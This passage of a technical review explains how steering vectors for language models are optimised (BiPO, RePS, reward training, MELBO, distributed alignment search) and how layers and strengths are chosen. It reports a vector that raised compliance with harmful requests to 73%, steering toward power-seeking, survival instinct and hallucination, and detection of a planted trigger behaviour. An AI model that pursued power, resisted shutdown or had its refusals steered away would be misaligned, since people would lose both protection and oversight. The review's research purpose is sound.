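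BiPO trains on complete responses. Let r_T be a response to question q that shows the target behaviour, and r_O one that shows the opposite. Write p₀ for probabilities from the unsteered model and p_v for probabilities with v added at one layer. Then define

Δ(v) = [log p_v(r_T | q) − log p₀(r_T | q)] − [log p_v(r_O | q) − log p₀(r_O | q)]

The first bracket is the amount by which steering raises the log-probability of the target response, and the second is the same amount for the opposite response. Δ is positive when steering favours the target. The one-directional loss is

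−log σ(βΔ(v)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when v is zero, and it falls towards zero as Δ grows. The constant β, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how large Δ must be before further increases barely reduce the loss. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model's weights on preferred and rejected responses.

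To make −v useful as well, BiPO draws a sign d, either +1 or −1, for each batch of examples and minimises

−log σ(dβΔ(dv))

When d is +1, this is the loss above. When d is −1, the algorithm subtracts v from the activations and reverses the preference, so the loss is low only if subtracting v favours the opposite response.

For example, suppose adding v raises the target's log-probability by 6 and lowers the opposite's by 4. Then Δ(v) = 10 and the loss is 0.31. Suppose also that subtracting v lowers the target's log-probability by only 1 and raises the opposite's by 1. Then Δ(−v) = −2, and the loss for d = −1 is 0.60, only slightly better than with no steering. Training on batches with d = −1 will therefore adjust v so that subtracting it favours the opposite more strongly.

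When v is very short, Δ is nearly linear, so Δ(−v) is about −Δ(v) and both values of the sampled sign give almost the same loss. This may be why Google DeepMind found that plain DPO, which has no sampled sign, trained vectors about as good as BiPO's. It recommended DPO for its simplicity.

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the vector at layer 15. They trained the vector on 642 power-seeking questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers to held-out questions from 1 to 4 for power-seeking. The average was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. For hallucination, adding a vector raised the score from 1.37 to 2.64, and the steered model agreed that NATO was a multinational rock band.

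They also trained a vector to make the model comply with harmful requests, using compliant answers from a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to comply. Adding the vector raised the model's compliance with the test requests from zero to 73%. When they subtracted the vector, an attack that appends a string of optimised characters to the request never succeeded, compared with 16% of the time without steering.

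### RePS: dropping the reference model

BiPO scores each response relative to its probability under the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues argue that this limits how well v steers the model when the desired text is something the model would almost never write, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They propose Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) instead.

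Let y be an ordinary response to instruction x, y_c a response that includes the concept, and |y| the number of tokens in y. RePS computes one margin with αv added and another with the direction removed:

Δ₊ = (β₊/|y_c|) log p_αv(y_c | x) − (1/|y|) log p_αv(y | x)

Δ₋ = (β₋/|y|) log p_null(y | x) − (1/|y_c|) log p_null(y_c | x)

Its loss is −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋). The weight β₊ is the larger of 1 and log p₀(y | x) − log p₀(y_c | x), so the concept response y_c gets more weight when the unsteered model assigns it a low probability. The weight β₋ has the same form with the two responses swapped, and is usually 1.

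The second margin replaces BiPO's subtraction of v with a one-sided ablation, in which RePS removes the component of h along v only when h·v is positive. The model should then prefer the ordinary response. BiPO requires −v to produce the opposite behaviour, which makes sense for power-seeking but not for behaviours with no clear opposite, such as mentioning apple trees.

Removing the reference model from BiPO's Δ changes the size of each response pair's gradient with respect to v but not its direction, because the unsteered probabilities don't depend on v. Suppose the unsteered model gives the ordinary response a log-probability of −50 and the concept response −250, and steering moves these to −60 and −200. BiPO's Δ is then 60 and its loss is 0.0025, so the pair contributes almost no gradient, even though the ordinary response is still e¹⁴⁰ times as probable as the concept response. In RePS,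 β₊ is 200 and, if both responses have 100 tokens, the first part of the loss is about 399, so the pair still contributes a large gradient.

With a weight that large, Δ₊ depends almost entirely on the probability of the concept response, much as the likelihood objective does. This may be why the two objectives produced vectors with high cosine similarity for the same concept.

Wu and colleagues compared the objectives on concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any rating is low. Training a RePS vector took five to eight minutes. The last column gives the score when a prompt asks for the concept, without a steering vector.

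| Model and layer | BiPO | Likelihood | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 |

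RePS scored highest of the three objectives every time, but it beat prompting only once. Its lead over likelihood was small in the Gemma 3 models. Repeated runs on a small development set differed by up to 0.05, so the gap of 0.011 in the 12B model means little. RePS had a clearer advantage in that model, 1.035 against 0.912, when researchers used negative strengths to suppress a concept that the prompt asked for.

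BiPO's very low scores may be due partly to its training strength rather than its reference model. Wu and colleagues trained the RePS and likelihood vectors with a strength drawn at random for each example, from 2 to 20 in the Gemma 2 models, but they trained BiPO with the strength fixed at 1. They say they chose BiPO's strengths to suit it. However, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the likelihood objective scored only 0.072 in the 2B model and 0.024 in the 9B model with the strength fixed at 1, against 0.663 and 0.788 with sampled strengths.

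The strength probably matters because of the optimiser, even though v could grow longer to compensate for a low strength. Adam, the usual choice, changes each entry of v by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. At strength 10, such a step changes the activation ten times as much as at strength 1, so v has a better chance of reaching a useful size before training ends.

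Bao and colleagues instead train the strength together with the vector, giving the strength a larger starting value and learning rate. Training them together removes the need to search for a good strength for each vector afterwards. It also raised the score with the likelihood objective from 0.663 to 0.736 in the 2B model. It made less difference with a preference objective, where the score rose from 0.947 to 0.982 in Qwen2.5-32B but fell from 0.892 to 0.886 in Gemma 2 9B.

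### Overfitting

A steering vector can overfit even though it has only a few thousand entries. Google DeepMind trained BiPO vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, this raised accuracy on validation questions by 16 percentage points, but a single update on one question also raised it by more than 10.

One question is unlikely to have taught the model to be truthful. The team later judged the dataset to be low quality and thought that the vector might only have made the model look for simple patterns in it. Validation questions from the same dataset can't reveal this, because they contain the same patterns. Accuracy had also appeared to rise on HaluEval, a separate test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, but this was due to an error that had reversed the correct answers. In the next version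 of Gemini, training on one question no longer gave a significant gain, and putting all 256 questions in the prompt gave 95% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for BiPO.

*COLD-Steer* (2026) objects that methods such as BiPO need repeated passes through the data, a search for good settings, and many labelled examples to generalise. *YaPO* (2026) found that BiPO's accuracy fluctuated during training, especially in lower-resource settings, and that the model often lost answers it had previously got right, so when training stops can matter a good deal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares BiPO vectors after 10, 15 and 20 passes through the data, at each of nine layers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

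In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), the preference loss depends on one of the settings the researchers were tuning, so a lower validation loss under one value of that setting need not mean a better vector. They therefore first picked the best vector for each value. They also found that training on the first 64 tokens of each response worked significantly better than training on all 512.

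### Length bias

BiPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so longer responses count for more. If steering raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a 10-token response contributes 1 to Δ and a 50-token response contributes 5.

Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, trained a vector to imitate the styles of 21 human maths tutors. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the tutors' dialogues, so that its replies resembled those of an average tutor. Each preference pair then compared a real tutor's reply with the model's reply at the same point in the conversation. The loss resembled BiPO's but left out the sampled sign. All the tutors shared one vector, and each tutor had a trained multiplier that set the vector's strength.

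At the full trained strength, α = 1, the steered model wrote longer replies. The researchers attribute this to the use of summed log-probabilities, because long tutor replies produced large margins, which pushed the vector towards continuing over stopping. They chose α = 0.5, at which the wording was slightly closer to the real tutors' than it was without steering. A language-model judge would have favoured a higher strength, since the share of comparisons in which it picked the steered reply as closer to the tutor's style rose from 54% to 58% as the strength increased.

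Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens, as RePS does, removes this weighting from the loss, but length can still distort the evaluation. Wu and colleagues got high scores when they trained without the token that marks the end of a response, and suspected that the judge simply gave longer answers higher scores.

### When the text breaks down

A preference loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses always lowers it, and lengthening the vector is often the easiest way to increase the margin. The margin can grow while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The loss is also computed on fixed responses, where the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of that response. It never has to continue its own steered text during training, so a vector that makes it repeat itself may go unnoticed.

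How text breaks down under strong steering depends partly on the training objective. Wu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 which herbs can be dried while steering it towards the concept of positive experiences. They set the steering strength to 40, twice the largest value used in training. The RePS vector produced rambling phrases about joyous gatherings, while the vector trained with the likelihood objective produced little more than commas and repeated short words.

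Fawzi and colleagues try to catch the problem during training. Their vectors steer a tutoring model towards moves such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain a step. In each round, the model writes replies with the current vectors added. A language model checks the replies for relevance and fluency, and only those that pass can become preferred examples. Even with this check, control was best at steering strengths (α) between 1 and 2, and both relevance and fluency dropped sharply above 2.

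Steering can also damage other abilities while the text stays fluent, and none of these losses measures that damage. Bao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B arithmetic problems while steering it towards unrelated concepts at every token. Its accuracy was 97% without steering and about 7% with vectors from either the likelihood or the preference objective. When a prompt asked for the same concepts instead, accuracy was 93%.

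## Optimising a direction for a reward or for an effect inside the model

Researchers can also optimise a vector without a target text. They can train it on a reward for the text the model writes, or on how far it moves a later layer's activations. They can also train a direction so that swapping the activations' components along it between two inputs swaps the outputs. As with target texts, training selects the vector for its effect, so the effect alone is weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

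### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) applied this to mathematics problems in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They trained one vector at the end of every layer and froze all the weights. Llama 3.1 8B needs 32 of these vectors, which contain about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it gave the correct answer inside a mathematical formatting command for a box, and 0 otherwise.

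For each problem x, the model writes N solutions with the current vectors in place. If r(x, y) is the reward for solution y and b(x) is the average reward over the N solutions, training moves the vectors s along the average of

a(x, y) ∇ log p_s(y | x), where a(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x)

Changing s along the gradient ∇ log p_s(y | x) makes y more probable. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, b is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update therefore shifts probability towards the correct solutions. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, so training requires a model that already produces some correct solutions.

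Because the model continues its own steered text here, a vector that causes endless repetition loses reward during training.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when training and test problems came from the same dataset. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, vectors | GSM8K, all weights | MATH, untrained | MATH, vectors | MATH, all weights |
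|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors achieved most of the gain that came from training all the weights, and in one case more. Where the untrained model scored near zero, the gain probably overstates how much the vectors improved its mathematical ability, because a model that never writes the box command scores zero however well it calculates.

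Sinii and colleagues take the results as evidence that the base models already had the necessary reasoning skills. Their argument depends on a stated working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. The experiment doesn't test this assumption. It is plausible, since a fixed vector carries no information about the particular problem, but later layers may respond to a large added vector in ways that ordinary text never causes.

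In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested a larger Qwen model and one of the same Llama models on six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3 before training, 42.9 with vectors at all layers and 43.8 with all weights trained. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the averages were 11.7, 25.8 and 26.4. For Qwen, the vectors thus achieved about 97% of the gain from training all weights, and for Llama about 96%.

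These scores come from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Always picking the most probable token raised the untrained scores to 24.8 in Qwen and 21.5 in Llama. In Llama, that is about 70% of what the vectors achieved. A good part of the vectors' gain may therefore come from making token selection less random.

The reward can be computed without correct answers. *Label-free steering* (2026) compares true labels with pseudo-labels, which need no answer key. With the same data and optimiser, pseudo-labels gave accuracy 1.2 to 2.2 points higher than true labels. A vector trained with a different optimiser on 80 times as many labelled problems scored 75.6% on MATH-500, against 72.0% for the label-free vector. The label-free vector scored lower even though it had trained on the test problems, without their answers.

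### What reward-trained vectors do at particular layers

Reinforcement learning guarantees at most a higher average reward on the training problems. The follow-up trained vectors one layer at a time to find out how they raise that reward.

The last layer's vector is the easiest to interpret because no later layer processes it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this vector alone raised the average score from 14.3 to 29.4, mainly by making "To" more probable as the first token of the solution. Appending "To" to every prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the vector made "Step" more probable as the first token and helped less. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs every later token.

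The vector one layer earlier acts mainly through the layer's MLP, which processes each token separately. When the researchers added this vector after the layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. In Qwen, it made "calculations" more likely relative to "solution" in one example, and it also made the markers that begin Python comments more likely.

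Vectors trained at middle layers scored higher in Qwen, up to 40.1 for a single vector, but their effects are harder to trace. Adding a vector at an early layer shifted the activations at each later layer in a direction nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. This suggests that the early vector does not turn into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the network, and that different layers' vectors work through different mechanisms. Sinii and colleagues also retrained a vector at two layers to be perpendicular to the original, and it performed worse at both.

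Calling the last-layer vector a "reasoning vector" would be misleading, because one opening word can reproduce much of its effect. A higher reward doesn't show whether the model reasons better or just begins its response in a better way.

### Fixed vectors in image models

Drawing a requested phrase or object seems to need a different change for every prompt, so it is a harder test for fixed vectors. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which starts from random noise and removes it over 40 steps using a transformer that processes image and text tokens together.

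The 188 trained vectors vary with the layer and the stage of the process but are the same for every prompt and every token of a given kind. Together they contain 0.29 million parameters. Other researchers had tuned the comparison models with reinforcement learning using LoRA, a method that adds the product of two small trained matrices to each of many weight matrices. Those LoRAs contained 18.8 million parameters.

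The vectors achieved 104.6% of the tuned model's gain in rendering requested text and 103.6% of its gain on PickScore, which predicts which images people prefer. Both 95% intervals lay above 100%. In a study, 25 raters preferred the steered images to those from the original model 65% and 62% of the time, and had no clear preference between the steered images and those from the tuned models.

Meral and colleagues also fitted vectors without a reward, by making the frozen model's predictions match those of a tuned model at each step. Across six tuned image models, the fitted vectors achieved 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain from tuning. The mean difference in activations between the tuned and frozen models achieved only 12% to 79%. For text rendering, the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to this mean difference kept 96% of their gain, so the mean difference contained little of the useful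 direction. The fitted PickScore vectors raised PickScore by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.7.

Attention explains how one fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts. Each image token has a query, which the model compares with a key from every other token to decide how much to read from it. If every text key shifts by the same vector δ, the odds that an image token reads from text rather than from the image change by a factor of

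exp(q·δ/√d)

where q is the token's query and d is its length. Suppose an image token gives text 20% of its attention. If q·δ/√d is 1, that share rises to about 40%, but if it is −1, the share falls to about 8%. The shift is constant, while its effect depends on the query, which depends on the image and the prompt. In the real model the match is only approximate, because a normalisation step before attention makes the shift differ between tokens.

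To test this route, the researchers had image tokens attend to the unsteered model's text keys and values, where values are the content that attention passes on. The fitted vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in text rendering and 10.5% of their gain in PickScore, while the tuned models kept only 26.4% and 24.5%. This is better evidence about mechanism than the matching scores, because it shows that the vectors and the tuned weights depend on the same route. The test concerns what tuning changes, so it doesn't show that the original model normally varies along these directions.

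The vectors worked less well for subjects that the original model couldn't draw. For six invented people, fitted vectors achieved 68% to 83% of the gain in facial likeness that ordinary fine-tuning on pictures produced, while a LoRA of the same size achieved 81% to 91%. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly steers the model towards what it can already compute.

A reward also does not penalise unwanted changes. The model tuned for PickScore lost 45% of its colour variation and nearly half of the variety among images generated from the same prompt. The vectors fitted to it reproduced both reductions almost exactly.

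### Maximising the change inside the model

A reward still requires the researcher to decide what counts as success. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, wanted to discover behaviours that nobody had thought to look for. Their method, often called MELBO after the title's initials, adds a vector v at an early layer and trains it to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. In its simplest form, it maximises

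Σₜ |zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)|², subject to |v| = R

where zₜ(v) is the later layer's activation for token t with v added, and zₜ(0) is the activation without it. The fixed length R stops the search from increasing the change simply by lengthening v. The researcher then reads the model's steered answers to find out what each vector does.

An example shows why the result differs from a random vector. Suppose the layers in between multiply a change along one direction by 20 and leave changes along the other 4,095 directions the same size. A vector of length 1 along the amplified direction then causes a change of length 20, while a random vector of length 1 causes a change of about 1.05, because almost none of it lies along that direction.

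Real layers aren't linear, so searches from different random starts can end at different vectors. Mack and Turner hoped that each vector would correspond to a different behaviour, and they often kept the vectors perpendicular to one another to get more variety. The vector's length, R, also needs tuning, because a small value has little effect and a large one produces gibberish. Their impression was that random vectors have no useful length between these extremes. At the lengths where trained vectors gave interesting answers, random ones usually just rephrased the unsteered answer.

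In one experiment, 32 vectors were trained on a single arithmetic prompt, which gives one solved example and then asks for a × b, where a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. Qwen-1.8B normally answers at once and is usually wrong, but with 7 of the 32 vectors it worked through the steps instead. One vector made it first answer 80, then reach the correct answer, 99, in its explanation. On the same task with other numbers, this vector raised accuracy from 11% to 63%.

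Another vector, in the larger Qwen-14B-Chat, made the model treat everyday questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, the steered model recommended raw fish. It also recommended fish for taming a wolf, which is wrong in the game. The unsteered model correctly named bones when the question mentioned Minecraft, so the vector disturbed the model's knowledge as well as changing the context.

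The most informative test used behaviours that Mack and Turner had planted themselves. They fine-tuned small Qwen models to solve arithmetic problems normally but to declare a love of cheese whenever a problem defined the variable *a* as 0 + 0. They then trained 100 vectors on one problem without this trigger. Two vectors produced the cheese response in the base model, and one did in the chat model. MELBO can therefore find a behaviour that the model has but the training prompt doesn't bring out. It failed to find a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition for multiplication on certain inputs. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long student replication, trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and again found several that seemed to correspond to real features.

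The objective guarantees only that later layers respond to a vector, and most of the vectors in the Qwen-14B-Chat experiment did nothing interesting. Mack and Turner argue that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be important because later computation evidently uses it, but this is too strong if "uses" refers to the model's ordinary operation. In the numerical example, activations might never vary along the direction that the layers multiply by 20. Adding a vector along it would still have a huge effect, but ablating the direction would change nothing.

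### Swapping one value between two inputs

Distributed alignment search (DAS) ties the direction more closely to the model's own activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The method can search for several dimensions at once, but the version closest to steering uses a single direction a of length 1. Given a base input and a source input with activations h_b and h_s, it replaces h_b with

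h′ = h_b + [(h_s − h_b)·a] a

This swap replaces the base activation's value along a with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. If h_b = (1, 2), h_s = (5, 3) and a = (1, 0), then h′ = (5, 2). Gradient descent adjusts a to maximise the probability of the source's output after the swap. If the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators", a swap along the right direction should make the model continue the base with "are" instead of "is".

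Swapping the value along a is a milder intervention than adding a vector of arbitrary length, because the model itself produced the new value. The combination of that value with the rest of the activation may still be one the model has not produced, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with swaps that create unnatural activations.

A perfect score does not establish what the swapped value represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They used DAS to look for a yes-or-no variable recording whether the first word implies the second. Swapping this variable gave the predicted output every time, but further analysis showed that the model stored the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.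 DAS also scored 100% on a separate network trained to compare pairs of objects for equality, but in that network the representation of the relation didn't break down into representations of the individual objects.

### Control tasks for a search that uses outputs

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with directions found without access to the model's outputs. It used 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers computed directions from 400 examples and tested swaps on another 100. They scored each swap by the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplied the odds of the source's word against the base's word. For example, if the base's word "is" starts out nine times as probable as the source's word "are", and the swap makes "are" nine times as probable as "is", the factor is 81 and the score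 is about 4.4.

They also gave every method a control task, which replaced the correct words with arbitrary ones. For gender agreement, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". Grammar doesn't link these words to the inputs, so an effect on the control task comes from the search and not from grammar the model has learned. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

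| Model | Measure | DAS | Linear probe | Mean difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | Effect | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.03 |
| Pythia 14M | Selectivity | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 1B | Effect | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 0.03 |
| Pythia 1B | Selectivity | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 | 0.04 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Effect | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Selectivity | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 | 0.02 |

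DAS had by far the largest effect in every model, but in the largest model it was less selective than the probe or the mean difference, because it could also produce most of its effect with arbitrary words. This can happen when the direction combines a component along which the inputs differ with another that affects the output.

Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect even in an untrained Pythia 1B with random weights. They note that earlier work had found the same for a variant of DAS. A random network has no mechanism for grammar, so a successful swap after optimisation can't by itself show that one exists.

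The controls show that the size of DAS's effect on the real tasks is poor evidence that it found the right direction, though they don't prove that it found the wrong one. A direction computed without the outputs has a smaller effect, but that effect is harder to attribute to the search.

### The sentiment study

DAS directions can nonetheless generalise well beyond their training data. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction separating positive from negative text. They used a template in which someone calls a film incredible or horrible and the model completes "This movie is". In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity was 0.87 between the DAS direction and the mean difference, and 0.99 between the mean difference and a logistic-regression probe.

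The researchers then tested directions from the template in Pythia 1.4B by swapping their values between real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The model had to classify each review as "Positive" or "Negative". The figures are for each method's best layer.

| Direction | Template outputs flipped | Treebank outputs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
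| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

On Treebank, where the text was unfamiliar and the answer words were different, the DAS direction flipped three times as many outputs as the mean difference. This is hard to explain if the search had only fitted the template. DAS generalised worse with more dimensions, as two flipped 49.0% of the Treebank outputs and three flipped 39.4%.

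Tigges and colleagues also ablated the sentiment direction, an intervention that neither DAS nor the mean difference optimises for. On the Treebank, this removed 76% of the model's classification accuracy above chance. Ablating the direction only at commas removed 36%, which suggests that the model collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. These results are much more direct evidence than the successful swaps that the model normally uses the direction. They don't show that the direction contains everything the model represents about sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) holds the described event fixed to examine whether the representation also varies with how a text expresses the sentiment.

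## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

To steer a model with a direction, the researcher must also choose a layer, the tokens to steer and a strength. Depending on these choices, the same direction can have no effect, change the model's behaviour or ruin the generated text.

### Relative strength

Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by r, the average length of an unsteered activation at the same layer:

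η = |αv| / r

If v has length 10 and α is 2, the added vector has length 20. η is then 0.2 where the average activation length is 100, and 0.05 where it is 400.

If v is perpendicular to an activation of average length, adding αv at relative strength η turns the activation by arctan η and makes it √(1 + η²) times as long. An η of 0.2 turns it by 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2%, while an η of 1 turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%.

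The unit chosen for α can greatly change the strength of steering. In the model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers, the average activation length at layers 22 to 24 ranges from about 244 to 391, while the mean-difference vectors have lengths of only 33 to 59. If α = 1 meant one full activation length instead of one mean difference, the push would be about seven times as large, which *FearCaut-Qwen* predicts would produce degenerate text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures α in activation lengths, but tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It uses each token's own activation length, so tokens with longer activations get a larger push.

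Steering strength can be set relative to the activation length at each layer, but the same relative strength can still have different effects because layers can differ in how much disturbance they tolerate. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales its strengths this way. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the activation length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, close to the output. The same settings therefore added vectors 2.5 times as long at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

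### The behaviour-capability frontier

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, published in November 2026, Raj looked for the largest change in behaviour that a mean-difference vector can produce without costing the model too much of its other abilities. The protocol has six steps:

1. Compute a vector for each behaviour at every layer, using only examples set aside for this purpose.
2. On validation questions, try α = 1 and α = −1 at every layer, and find the layer where the two behaviour scores differ most.
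3. Test the nine layers centred on that one at nine strengths from −2 to 2. Keep the layer with the largest sum of its best gain in each direction.
4. With the layer fixed, measure accuracy at each strength on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations).
5. Choose the strength with the largest behavioural gain among those that stay within a capability-loss budget on all three benchmarks. If no other strength qualifies, choose α = 0.
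6. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new behaviour questions and new benchmark questions. Do not choose again if they fail.

The budgets were losses of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points of accuracy. A strength is within budget only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is a loss no larger than the budget. For example, an estimated loss of 1 point with an interval from −2.5 to +0.5 fails the 1-point budget but passes the 3-point one.

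Raj applied the protocol to Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Two steering directions for each behaviour in each of the four models gave 56 cases per budget. The selected layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and 17 to 19 in Qwen, which has 28. A good layer in one model is therefore a poor guide to where to steer another, even as a fraction of depth.

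The behavioural gains on validation questions carried over to held-out ones. Across the 109 distinct nonzero interventions, the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour rose by an average of 0.125 on validation questions and 0.124 on held-out ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. Control vectors without the learned direction produced almost no gain.

Staying within the capability budget was harder. In the table, an intervention counts as surviving if its behavioural gain was clearly above zero on held-out questions and the model's accuracy stayed within budget on new benchmark questions.

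| Budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Survived both tests | Survival among nonzero cases | Survival among all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 interventions kept their behavioural gain, but only 9 passed the capability test. Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage. For example, if steering corrects the model's answers to 4% of 1,500 questions and makes another 4% wrong, accuracy stays the same. But the confidence interval for the change still extends more than 1 point below zero, so the intervention fails.

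The selection rule probably adds to the failures because it chooses the largest gain within the budget. This favours strengths close to the limit, some of which passed the first capability test by luck.

A budget also protects only the abilities that the researcher measures. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems, which were not used in the selection, fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles. The loss from which perplexity is calculated tended to rise more at higher relative strengths (rank correlation 0.819).

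The protocol may also miss better interventions, because it fixes the layer before capability is measured. Steering at a nearby layer with a slightly smaller behavioural gain might damage capability much less.

### Why the best layer needs new data

Suppose a vector has no effect at any of a model's 32 layers, but each measured gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best layer will appear to gain about 6 points on average. This chance result would look like an effect if it were reported on the same questions used to choose the layer, but the gain at that layer would average zero on new questions.

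The measured effect at the chosen layer is also inflated when the vector does work, because that layer tends to be one where the error was favourable. Trying several strengths at each layer adds more chances for a favourable error. The errors at neighbouring layers are usually similar, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

In Raj's experiment, the average behavioural gain hardly fell on held-out questions, so the inflation was tiny, probably because the real differences between settings were large compared with the noise. But a researcher can't know this in advance, and the inflation could be much larger with a weak vector or only a few dozen questions.

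Layer selection can also bias a comparison between methods. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used training data to pick a block of five neighbouring layers, but searched with mean-difference vectors only. It then compared methods at those layers, which the paper acknowledges slightly favours the mean difference. A fairer design would search for layers separately for each method, with the same number of attempts.

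Other selection rules limit the damage in different ways. *SteeringSafety* (2025) searches the middle layers and whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, and discards any setting whose KL divergence on unrelated instructions exceeds 0.1. This takes less compute than running benchmarks, but a small change in next-token probabilities can still change the answer to a problem. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the largest strength at which the text doesn't degenerate, then searching below it for the strength at which the concept is most present, within a limit on quality loss.

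Some methods do not rely on a single sweep to choose the layer. *TopoSteer* (2026) scores layers by the geometry of the activations used to build the vectors, and *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose a layer for each input.

### Setting the strength for a trial with people

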